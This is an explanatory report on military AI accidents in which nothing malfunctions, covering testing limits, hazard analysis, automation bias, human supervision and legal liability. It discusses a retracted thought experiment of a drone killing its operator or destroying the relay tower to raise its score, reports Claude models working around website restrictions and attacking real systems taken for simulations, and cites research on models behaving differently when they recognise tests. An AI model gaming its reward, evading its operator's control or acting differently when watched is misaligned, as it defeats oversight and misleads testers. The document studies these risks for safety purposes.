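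Even the military may not have the records needed to settle the question. In February 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer announced that Maven had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Central Command could not confirm AI's role afterwards and said it "did not know".

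## Can testing reveal these accidents before a system is used?

Testing can reveal some of these accidents if testers try the conditions that cause them. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification suits the system's purpose and place of use. A machine that causes an accident without malfunctioning has met its specification, so it could still pass verification. Verifying the altitude displays on the Vincennes would have meant checking that each console showed the right number, which they did. Validating them would have meant asking a crew in a noisy mock battle whether an aircraft was climbing.

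Validation is harder because there is no document to compare the machine with. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain used for driverless cars, which describes the specific conditions in which a system should behave properly. Testers can then test the system up to the limits of those conditions, and users know when they are outside them. General-purpose models have no such description, and Khlaaf argues that this makes their risks intractable to evaluate, because the models have too many possible uses.

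ARI wants Congress to require something similar before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to document their training data, the system's known failure modes and its suitable uses. Such a document for Maven would have listed Afghanistan but not Ukraine, which might have saved time in 2022. But an army cannot always stay within the conditions its software was built for, and an enemy who learns those conditions will try to force the army out of them.

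### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system goes wrong with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system goes wrong less than once in 100,000 uses, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If they see a failure, they need more:

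| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 300,000 |
| 1 | About 474,000 |
| 2 | About 630,000 |

An error rate of one in 100,000 is not an especially demanding standard. Patriot batteries in 2003 made about one fatal error for every 100,000 encounters with friendly aircraft, on the rough assumption that each flight passed five batteries. Those 300,000 trials without an error would therefore show only that a new system was probably no worse than the Patriot.

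Running 300,000 live trials would take 5.7 years at one every ten minutes, day and night. Strictly speaking, testers would also have to start again whenever developers changed the software, since the new version might behave differently. Computer simulation can run that many trials quickly, but the results depend on how well the simulation matches the world.

Testers can also easily run trials that aren't independent. If they run 1,000 scenarios 300 times each, and the program gives the same answer every time a scenario is repeated, they have 1,000 independent trials, not 300,000, and the bound is 3 in 1,000.

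The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the tests. If 300 of the 300,000 trials took place in fog, the clean record shows only that the failure rate in fog is probably below 3/300, or 1 percent. On a coast that is foggy half the time, the system's overall failure rate could then be about 0.5 percent, 500 times the rate its makers thought they had ruled out. A clean record gives no bound for a condition that never appeared in the trials.

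### Six fighters at the date line

In February 2007 six American F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their computers crashed at the international date line. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, quotes a retired general who told CNN that the aircraft lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications. They got back safely, and engineers soon corrected the fault. Wood attributes it to code that could not handle a sudden jump backwards in time. (The fighters were going from Hawaii to Japan, so the date would actually have jumped forwards. Longitude also switches from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east near the line, which might have caused the crash instead.)

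Under the definitions used for the earlier cases, this was probably a malfunction, since the specification for a fighter that crosses oceans presumably required it to work on both sides of the date line. But it shows how testing can miss a foreseeable condition. Test flights over the United States could not have revealed the problem, however many hours they lasted. Yet everyone involved knew where the line was, and a crossing should have been easy to simulate on the ground.

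Testers have good methods for conditions they have thought to list. If a system has 30 settings that can each be on or off, there are more than a billion combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every on/off combination of any two settings. These tests find faults that occur only when two conditions coincide. The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 required at least four: a false missile track, a battery in automatic mode, a launcher that someone had just made ready, and a friendly aircraft nearby.

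Scharre concludes that nobody can verify a complex system under all possible conditions, because it can interact with itself and its surroundings in too many ways. Better testing lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists insufficient testing and impossible testing as separate causes of failure. More money can fix only insufficient testing. Several other causes on the list arise outside the machine, such as users finding new uses for it or its surroundings changing after launch.

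### Looking for hazards without waiting for a failure

Testers can't try everything, so they have to choose what to test. The traditional methods look for ways that parts could fail. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from a bad outcome and work back to the failures that could combine to produce it. Khlaaf argues that such techniques, developed for hardware that fails at random, are a poor way to find design problems in AI.

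Nancy Leveson, who separated reliability from safety, developed an alternative called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen with or without a broken part. An analyst could apply STPA to an imaginary gun that defends an airfield against drones. The gun's software fires at anything it classifies as a hostile drone unless an operator has ordered it to hold fire.

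The analysts first list the *losses* they want to prevent, such as the death of a friendly crew or the destruction of the airfield. They then identify *hazards*, which are system states that could lead to those losses. For example, the gun might be free to fire while a friendly helicopter is in range, or not free to fire while a hostile drone is approaching.

Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom, and what information comes back. The commander gives the operator rules, the operator gives the software permission to fire or an order to hold, and the software controls the gun. In the other direction, the radar sends data to the software, the software sends information to the operator's screen, and the air traffic office tells the operator which helicopters to expect.

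The analysts then take each order in the diagram and look for *unsafe control actions*. STPA asks the same four questions about every order. For "hold fire", the answers might be:

| How the order could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A helicopter approaches and the gun stays free to fire |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The operator holds fire during a drone attack |
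| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator orders a hold after the gun has started firing |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The operator lifts the hold after one helicopter lands, while a second is still in the air |

Finally, they look for *causal scenarios* that explain how each unsafe action could happen. In the last row, the traffic office may have reported "the supply flight" without saying that it consisted of two helicopters. The second was delayed and the screen didn't list aircraft still to come, so the operator saw one land and thought the whole flight had arrived. The radio, the screen and the gun all worked. A similar belief that every friendly aircraft had landed contributed to the Gettysburg's attack on two American jets in 2024.

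This analysis adds a requirement that the hold stay in place until the traffic office confirms that every expected aircraft has landed. It also gives testers a specific scenario to try, flying in two helicopters ten minutes apart. An engineer checking the gun's parts for breakages would have had no reason to think of either.

Leveson reports that analysts applied STPA to the American ballistic missile defence system before its deployment and looked for ways it could launch an interceptor by accident. They found so many that the government delayed deployment and testing for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was doing what its designers intended. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, compared STPA with older methods on a safety system from a nuclear power plant. By Leveson's account, only the STPA team found a sequence of events that had occurred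 at a real plant and that the analysts did not know about.

This is encouraging, but the accounts come from the method's inventor, and two cases can't show how many dangerous scenarios STPA misses. The method still depends on what analysts can imagine, though it helps them do so more systematically. It might have helped with the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Analysts could have asked what would happen if the satellite reported a launch that had not occurred, even without foreseeing mirror-like clouds over Montana, and they could have responded by adding a second satellite with a different view.

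Researchers have begun to apply STPA to advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a published argument for how a company could safely use an AI agent that might try to leak the company's data. The analysis identified causes that less structured methods may miss, and Mylius suggests using STPA alongside tests of what models can do. Learned systems make the last step of STPA harder. An analyst can ask a human operator what they believed, or read the rules in an ordinary program, but can rarely say why a neural network classified a helicopter as a drone. The remedy then usually has to come from outside the network, as with the list of expected aircraft.

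### The drone that never attacked its operator

On June 1, 2023, the Guardian reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The report was based on a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a conference in London the month before. In Hamilton's story, the drone earned points for destroying air-defence sites, but a human operator could forbid an attack, so the drone killed the operator. When its makers trained it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

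No such simulation had taken place. The story was retracted a day later, and Hamilton explained that it was a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to," Hamilton said, calling the outcome plausible. According to Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, many people, including reporters, had believed the story.

The logic is still worth following, because the drone in the story does what its score rewards. Let each destroyed site be worth one point, and let the operator forbid three attacks out of ten:

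| What the drone does | Original score | Score with 50 points off for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator and attacks all ten sites | 10 | −40 |
| Destroys the tower and attacks all ten sites | 10 | 10 |

The penalty stops one harmful action, but another still raises the drone's score just as much. Its designers would be horrified, yet the drone has met its specification both times if the specification is only the score, and has broken it if the specification also includes obeying the operator.

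Some campaigners said that the story, though untrue, showed an urgent need for international law. Wood, a philosopher who studies the ethics of war, argued instead that testing exists to find behaviour like this, and that a drone that fired on its operator in a test would not pass the Pentagon's review. If every bad result brings demands to cancel the project, developers will learn to hide them. The F-22's developers, for example, could have kept the aircraft away from the date line until a war required them to cross it.

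Wood is right that a simulated death can reveal a bad scoring rule without harming anyone. But the simulation needs validating too, because it contains only what its programmers put into it. The drone can attack the tower only if the tower is in the simulation, can be destroyed, and relays the operator's orders. A team that had not thought of the tower as a possible target might easily have left it out, and the drone would then have passed the test.

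Wood also goes further, but less convincingly. Two writers at the US Army War College have proposed testing robots in situations for which they are badly organised or equipped, to see whether they invent new ways of fighting. Wood suggests that a drone that found a way around its operator would have failed, but would also have come close to showing that kind of initiative. Such initiative resembles the "persistence" that led Claude models to work around restrictions on real websites. Developers who reward it in tests need to be sure which limits the system will try to get around.

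### When a model can tell that it is in a test

The calculations about clean trials depend on a system behaving the same way in tests as in use. That is a reasonable assumption for a simple image classifier, which gives the same answer to the same picture anywhere, but a doubtful one for language models, which can often recognise a test.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mix of test transcripts and records of real use. If shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

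Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In Chupilkin's experiment, models became much less willing to start a war when they were told in the prompt that their alignment was being tested. The experiment does not show how they behave when they only suspect a test. Still, an armed force that relied on scores from the announced test would have greatly underestimated its AI adviser's willingness to start a war.

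If a model recognises 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, only 60,000 of 300,000 trials without a failure would be informative about its behaviour in use. The upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. In practice, testers may not know which trials the model recognised, and those it did not recognise may be unusual in other ways, so testers could not calculate even this higher bound.

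It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test. Claude models, for example, attacked real computer systems that they had apparently taken for simulations. A model that has seen thousands of invented wars in training and testing might mistake a real war for another exercise.

More realistic tests would help with both problems, but crises and battles are among the hardest situations to simulate well. Records of real use are better evidence, though they don't exist until the system is in service.

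### What the Pentagon requires

The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to go through rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing, both during development and in operational conditions. The testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will work as expected against opponents who adapt. The weapons must also keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or request further input from its operator.

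Several of these duties address problems that caused the accidents described earlier:

| Duty in the directive | Earlier case that shows the need for it |
|---|---|
| Test against adaptive opponents using realistic countermeasures | Marines who hid from a detector under a cardboard box |
| Show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs | The Patriot order to make launchers ready, which caused one to fire |
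| Give operators transparent feedback on the system's status | The Gettysburg's crew, who did not know that their IFF was faulty |
| Monitor for changes in the surroundings that call for more testing | Maven's move from Afghanistan to Ukraine |

The directive also requires testing of changes made after the first round of operational tests. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected opponents differ substantially from those already approved.

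The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It requires the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, as well as "concrete, testable requirements" for all the *non-AI* parts of a weapon. For AI, the equivalent duty is to help write testable requirements for the department's ethical principles, one of which is reliability within defined uses. A requirement based on that principle could set a maximum error rate for a target detector in fog, for example, but the directive does not give one.

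The directive's scope is also limited. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need the senior review, although they still need testing. This exemption probably covers many uses of Patriot and Aegis. The directive does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon system, so it may not cover a program that only recommends targets. If it does not, its testing requirements would not have applied to the software that helped planners choose targets on the day of the Minab strike.

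Testing also requires staff. The directive gives much of the responsibility for checking the tests to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is supposed to be independent of the people who buy weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services have their own testers, but the smaller office must judge weapons whose behaviour is harder to test, while the Pentagon wants them sooner.

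The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 set a deadline of September 3 for updating the directive. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a law firm's summary, says the memorandum also calls for testing AI systems for security and reliability.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update would pose to American troops and their allies, and asked how the department would reduce those risks if the update shortened testing. A Senate defence bill would make some of the directive's testing procedures law for fully autonomous weapons. The department would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy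 Is Up For Debate*. Incident reports would be particularly useful for accidents in which nothing malfunctions, because they describe conditions that the testers did not think of.

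## Does a person who approves or supervises the machine prevent these accidents?

Sometimes, but people are better at stopping a machine from repeating a mistake than at preventing the first one. Preventing the first means recognising one bad output among many good ones before it does any harm. After that, there are often signs of trouble, such as wreckage or a shout over the radio. Scharre points out that supervisors may not learn of a failure until it has happened, so they are mainly useful for limiting the damage. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not prevent two mistaken shootdowns, but Scharre thinks that a Patriot nobody could halt might have caused many more. The danger continued after a Patriot shot down a Tornado, and another battery soon locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and destroyed its radar.

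When a system is working as designed, its wrong outputs usually look just like its right ones, so a person can reject one only with information from another source and enough time to use it. An American F-15E crew had both on April 17, 1999, when they launched a guided weapon at coordinates in Serbia where headquarters believed there was a radar. A camera in the weapon's nose sent back pictures, and three seconds before impact the officer steering it saw what looked like a church steeple and diverted the weapon into an empty field. Stanislav Petrov also had independent reasons to doubt the Soviet alarm of 1983.

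### Experiments on automation bias

People may fail to correct a machine even when they have the information to do so. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, can lead them to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

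Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

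People who knew least about AI changed their answers after 20 percent of the AI's recommendations. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Some of the changes corrected mistakes, so these figures are not error rates. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes were corrections for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70 percent for those who knew a lot.

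In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
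|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice (share of all rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong (adjusted for age, practice score and other differences) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right (share of all rounds with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

This is encouraging for armed forces, though even the cadets followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve. Their training may explain the difference, but the study did not test that. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, and their practice scores were barely better than guessing, so it was more reasonable for them to take advice.

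The last row is probably weak evidence of distrust, though Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion. It seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so the cadet had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had it. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, which is nearly all of them.

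The experiment may also overstate how careful people are at work. Participants had to give their own answer before seeing the machine's, whereas someone reviewing a list of targets usually sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent one. Having reviewers give their own answer first would be a simple safeguard, at least where there is time.

A more reliable machine can make its supervisor less useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a machine makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 recommendations and its supervisor catches 80, so 20 get through. A better machine makes only ten mistakes in the same number of recommendations, but its supervisor has grown used to agreeing and catches two. Eight mistakes get through instead of 20, but the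 supervisor now catches only 20% of them, down from 80%.

### When a correct action confuses the operator

Supervisors can also make mistakes when the machine is working correctly. In an automation surprise, a machine does what its designers intended, but its operator does not expect it and misunderstands what is happening. For example, a driver might set adaptive cruise control to 70 miles per hour, then follow a slow lorry for ten minutes and forget the setting. When the lorry turns off, the car accelerates as designed, and the startled driver may brake hard in front of the vehicle behind.

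Scharre's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Its airspeed sensors froze in bad weather, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. Within 11 seconds they recognised that they had lost their speed readings. The aircraft was still flying normally, but the pilots then made a series of errors that caused it to stall. Scharre blames this partly on displays and automatic processes that made the aircraft's behaviour hard to follow. The frozen sensors were a minor fault, and the pilots' response did far more harm.

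A supervisor who doesn't anticipate what a weapon will do can let it fire by mistake or stop it when it should fire. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to ready in 2003 did not expect one to fire. Another supervisor might think a battery's behaviour looked strange and halt it, even though it was correctly engaging a missile.

A supervisor can also take a long time to find out what is wrong. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, several automatic safety systems and the operators all reacted within 13 seconds. But the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed when it should have been open, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. The search might have taken longer if every valve had been working and the plan for using them had been wrong, because the operators would have had no broken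 part to find.

### Damage potential

Scharre lists the factors behind a weapon's damage potential (the harm it can do before someone stops it) without giving a formula, but multiplying them gives a rough upper limit:

damage potential = harm per wrong action × actions per minute × minutes until correction × number of identical units

The harm per action depends on the warhead and on what is nearby. The number of actions cannot exceed the ammunition each unit carries.

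A hypothetical air-defence launcher carries 16 missiles and fires two a minute. Its software mistakes a certain kind of friendly aircraft for a missile, and the supervisor needs three minutes to realise this and stop the firing. Twenty launchers use the same software, and in the worst case they all meet such aircraft at the same time.

| Human control | Wrong shots by one launcher | Wrong shots by 20 launchers |
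|---|---|---|
| In the loop, and the operator refuses after seeing the first mistake | 1 | 20 |
| On the loop, with a three-minute delay | 6 | 120 |
| Out of the loop, until the missiles run out | 16 | 320 |

A radio warning from the first crew could save many of those aircraft. Requiring approval for each shot sharply reduces the total, but it doesn't prevent the first shot from each launcher.

The row for a human in the loop depends on the operator quickly learning that the first shot was a mistake. With air strikes, that can take much longer. If a headquarters approves 40 targets an hour and gets reliable damage reports a day later, it will have approved 960 more targets by the time it learns of its first mistake. If one target in 100 is wrong, about ten of those 960 will also be mistakes. Although a person approved every strike, the damage potential is closer to that of a weapon with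 nobody in the loop.

### The same error in two anti-radar weapons

Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar signals. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and has little ability to search, so its crew has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft that dives into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its crew needs only a rough idea of where enemy radars might be.

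Suppose both have the same flaw and mistake a certain kind of civilian radar for an enemy one. Each can destroy only one target, so the most harm either can do is about the same. But the Harpy is far more likely to encounter one of these civilian radars. If they switch on at random, the expected number of encounters is proportional to the area a weapon covers multiplied by the time it spends there.

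Let one such radar switch on per hour in every 10,000 square kilometres, and let the HARM's seeker cover 20 square kilometres and the Harpy's search 1,000. (These areas are invented, but the flight times are Scharre's.)

HARM: 20 × 0.075 hours ÷ 10,000 = 0.00015 encounters

Harpy: 1,000 × 2.5 hours ÷ 10,000 = 0.25 encounters

The HARM has about a 1 in 6,700 chance of meeting at least one of these radars, and the Harpy has about a 22 percent chance. With the same software, the Harpy has about 1,700 times the exposure because it flies 33 times as long and covers 50 times the area.

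A HARM crew can consider whether a particular radar stands next to a hospital, but a Harpy crew can judge only whether attacking radars in the area is acceptable in general. Correcting a mistake is also slower with the Harpy. If a unit launches one weapon every ten minutes, it never has more than one HARM in the air, but after two and a half hours it could have 15 Harpies searching. The crew can stop launching as soon as it learns of the flaw, but may be unable to recall the Harpies already in flight.

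A reusable drone with the same seeker could be even more dangerous, because it could carry several missiles and fly for 8 to 24 hours. But the drone could send a picture of each target to a person and wait for approval. Scharre says this would need relatively little bandwidth and would bring the risk back down to about that of the HARM.

### How much control do air-defence crews have?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that approval and supervision have already lost much of their value in air defence. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems from around the world and studied accidents involving four of them. As designers automated more tasks, crews went from controlling the weapons to watching them. Bode and Watts say this has left people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Operators may have nothing to do for hours, then only a few seconds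 to veto a decision whose basis they don't understand.

A legal requirement for human control may achieve little. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile-defence systems use lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. According to Hawley, the Patriot researcher, the requirement can amount to little more than having a "warm body" at the controls.

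According to Bode and Watts, operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around them, and can question the machine's choice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not fully meet any of these conditions.

This evidence is more useful for explaining how supervision fails than for estimating how often it does. Bode and Watts chose accidents, so their cases leave out occasions when an operator stopped a bad engagement. One case fits their argument only partly. On January 8, 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. An Iranian commander said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach superiors for authorisation and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think the battery was probably in manual mode, because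 software would be unlikely to confuse two things that fly so differently. If so, a person had control but too little time and information to use it well.

### The case for human-machine teams

Scharre proposes dividing the work so that people and machines catch different mistakes. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, automatically marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The machine tracks many aircraft more reliably than a person could, and the person may notice something the programmers did not plan for. Each also provides some protection if the other fails.

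This is a better design than asking someone to watch a machine and agree with it, though Scharre's evidence is one operator's description rather than error rates. His other example is chess, in which a person working with a program could once beat either alone. He concedes that the person adds nothing when each move must take less than about a minute, and he expected that limit to rise as programs improved, so the person's contribution was likely to be temporary even in slow games. People have a more lasting role in war because a targeting program, unlike a chess program, may lack information it needs, such as the fact that a military building has become a school.

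Approval can take too long, however, and at least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire without it. The crews usually work on the ship or base they are defending, so they can physically switch the weapon off. A remote supervisor depends on a communications link and software, and the same fault or cyber attack that misdirects the weapon could disable both.

### Can people check targets at the speed of AI?

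At a hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed the erosion of meaningful human control among the concerns. The five witnesses came from human-rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software.

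Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to CNN. That may be accurate, but it doesn't address the witnesses' doubts about whether a person's approval is a real check. CNN also reported that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

For fixed targets, whether human approval prevents these accidents depends largely on staffing. One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, while ten officers on duty at all times would have more than 14 minutes. However, armed forces buy this software partly so that they need fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. At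 half an hour per target, those 20 people would need 25 hours to check 1,000 targets.

Operators who have time to review a recommendation may not use it. Just Security cites reports that Israeli operators often treated recommendations from Lavender, a program that searched for suspected combatants in Gaza, as though they were human decisions. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the outcomes reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, giving operators more time would have changed little, because they were applying a standard their commanders had set.

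Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced on July 17, that would require human oversight of lethal AI-enabled weapons and require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI. This would help when software misidentifies a vehicle. But at Minab the mistake was in an intelligence agency's target data, so a commander who checked the target against that data would have found no discrepancy. A second source helps only if it doesn't contain the same mistake as the first, whether or not either uses AI.

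### Limits that do not depend on anyone noticing

A limit on where or how long a weapon may attack works even if its supervisor is asleep, misled or cut off. Even if the Harpy crew didn't know about the flaw, reducing the search to 500 square kilometres and one hour would lower the expected number of encounters with the wrong kind of radar from 0.25 to 0.05. The chance of at least one such encounter would fall from 22 to about 5 percent.

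Tight limits on the search may also make the weapon miss its real target. If the crew has no idea where the enemy's radar is, halving the search halves the chance of finding it. Tight limits are therefore most practical for armed forces with good intelligence, or for defending a fixed place.

Limits on the type of target are less dependable, because the machine has to recognise the type. A rule that a weapon may attack only military radars gives no protection when the weapon's software mistakes a civilian radar for a military one. Such limits can still reduce harm if they rely on a distinction the machine is unlikely to get wrong. For example, a weapon that homes in on radio signals will rarely attack a person on foot. Scharre sees little military need for fully autonomous weapons aimed at people, since people on foot move slowly enough for someone to approve each attack.

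A limit enforced by software could fail if the weapon's clock or position is wrong, as the Patriot's tracking failed at Dhahran because of a clock error. A physical limit, such as a small fuel tank or magazine, is harder to defeat. Designers also have to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its supervisor. Scharre describes three options: it could attack only targets that people have already approved, attack those and defend itself, or go on choosing new targets. Under the third option, nobody can stop the weapon once it loses contact.

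Today's supervised defensive weapons already operate mostly within narrow limits, protecting ships, vehicles and bases against incoming missiles and other objects. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) reports proposals to extend autonomous targeting to ground operations and cities. A small area of a city can contain thousands of civilians, so a limit that would be safe at sea might not be safe there.

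Unlike these limits, a maximum age for the data might have saved the school in Minab, where missiles flew directly to a building that people had chosen. If the software had blocked any target that nobody had re-examined within the past year, for instance, staff would have had to look at the site again or leave it off the list. Someone could still look carelessly, but the check would no longer depend on a hurried person suspecting that something was wrong.

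## Who is responsible when nothing broke and nobody intended the harm?

A company can owe compensation for an accident even if its product met its specification and nobody meant any harm. But American courts often reject such claims when the accident happens in war, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. So when a military accident involves no malfunction, there may be nobody whom victims can sue or prosecutors can charge.

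### Manufacturing defects and design defects

American product liability law separates malfunctions from bad designs, calling the first manufacturing defects and the second design defects. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, defined both in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective.

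Arnold and Toner's imaginary taxis, which braked for a singer's face on bus advertisements, show how the tests differ. If one taxi brakes because a worker fitted its camera crookedly, a court can compare that taxi with the design, and the company is liable no matter how careful it was. But taxis that all brake for the printed face match the design, so the injured person usually has to propose a better one.

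The court then weighs the cost of a safer design against the cost of the collisions it would have prevented. Suppose a sensor that can distinguish a poster from a person costs $300 per taxi, or $3 million for 10,000 taxis. If it would have prevented 80 collisions costing $50,000 each, or $4 million in all, leaving it out looks unreasonable. If each collision cost $30,000, the total would be $2.4 million, and the company would probably win. The company could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the advertisements. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, a test the company might fail because few passengers expect a taxi to brake for a poster.

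Bugs fit this scheme poorly because they depart from the intended design but are present in every copy. American courts have not fully settled how to classify them, or when software counts as a product. European Union members have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a directive that explicitly treats software as a product. Its single test for a defect is whether the product provides the safety people are entitled to expect. Makers can generally still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

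### The government-contractor defence

In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, a division of United Technologies, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000, which an appeals court overturned. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

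1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government about any dangers that the contractor knew of and the government did not.

Because of the second condition, the defence seldom helps a company whose product malfunctioned. It is most useful to a company whose product did harm while following an approved specification. The third condition discourages contractors from hiding dangers, but it covers only dangers they know about, so a company that never looked for any has nothing to report. (Suing the Navy was not an alternative, because American courts do not let service members or their families claim damages from the government for injuries connected with military service.)

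The defence may be weaker for systems that learn. The Supreme Court wanted to be sure that an official had considered the design feature in question. It gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The manufacturer can add a safety feature without breaking the contract, so it can be liable for leaving it out. A contract for a detector that must recognise 90 percent of vehicles looks similar, because no official decided which visual cues the detector would rely on.

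Contractors have even stronger protection in combat. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, victims' families sued both the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims because the shootdown was part of a combat operation, so it did not need to decide whether the displays were badly designed.

### Intent, knowledge and precautions

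The law of war imposes duties on states and makes some violations crimes for which individuals can go to prison. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, attacking a civilian building is a war crime only if the attack on it was intentional. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that the United States has not joined the treaty but accepts much of its substance as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law.

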